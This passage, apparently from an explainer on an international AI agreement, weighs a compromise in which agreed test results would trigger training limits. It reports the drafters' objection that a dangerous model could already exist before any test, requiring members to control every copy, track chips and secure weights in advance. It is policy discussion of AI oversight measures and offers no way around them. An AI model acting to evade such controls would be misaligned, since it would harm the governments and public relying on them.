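One compromise would be to start with notices and joint tests, and agree now on which test results would bring a training limit into force. A government that doubted the danger would then have to accept the limit only if the evidence appeared. The drafters object that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will emerge, so the evidence might be a finished model that was already dangerous. Limiting further training would not be enough then, and members would have to control every copy of the model. To be able to do that, they would need to start tracking chips and securing model weights well before any test triggered the limit.
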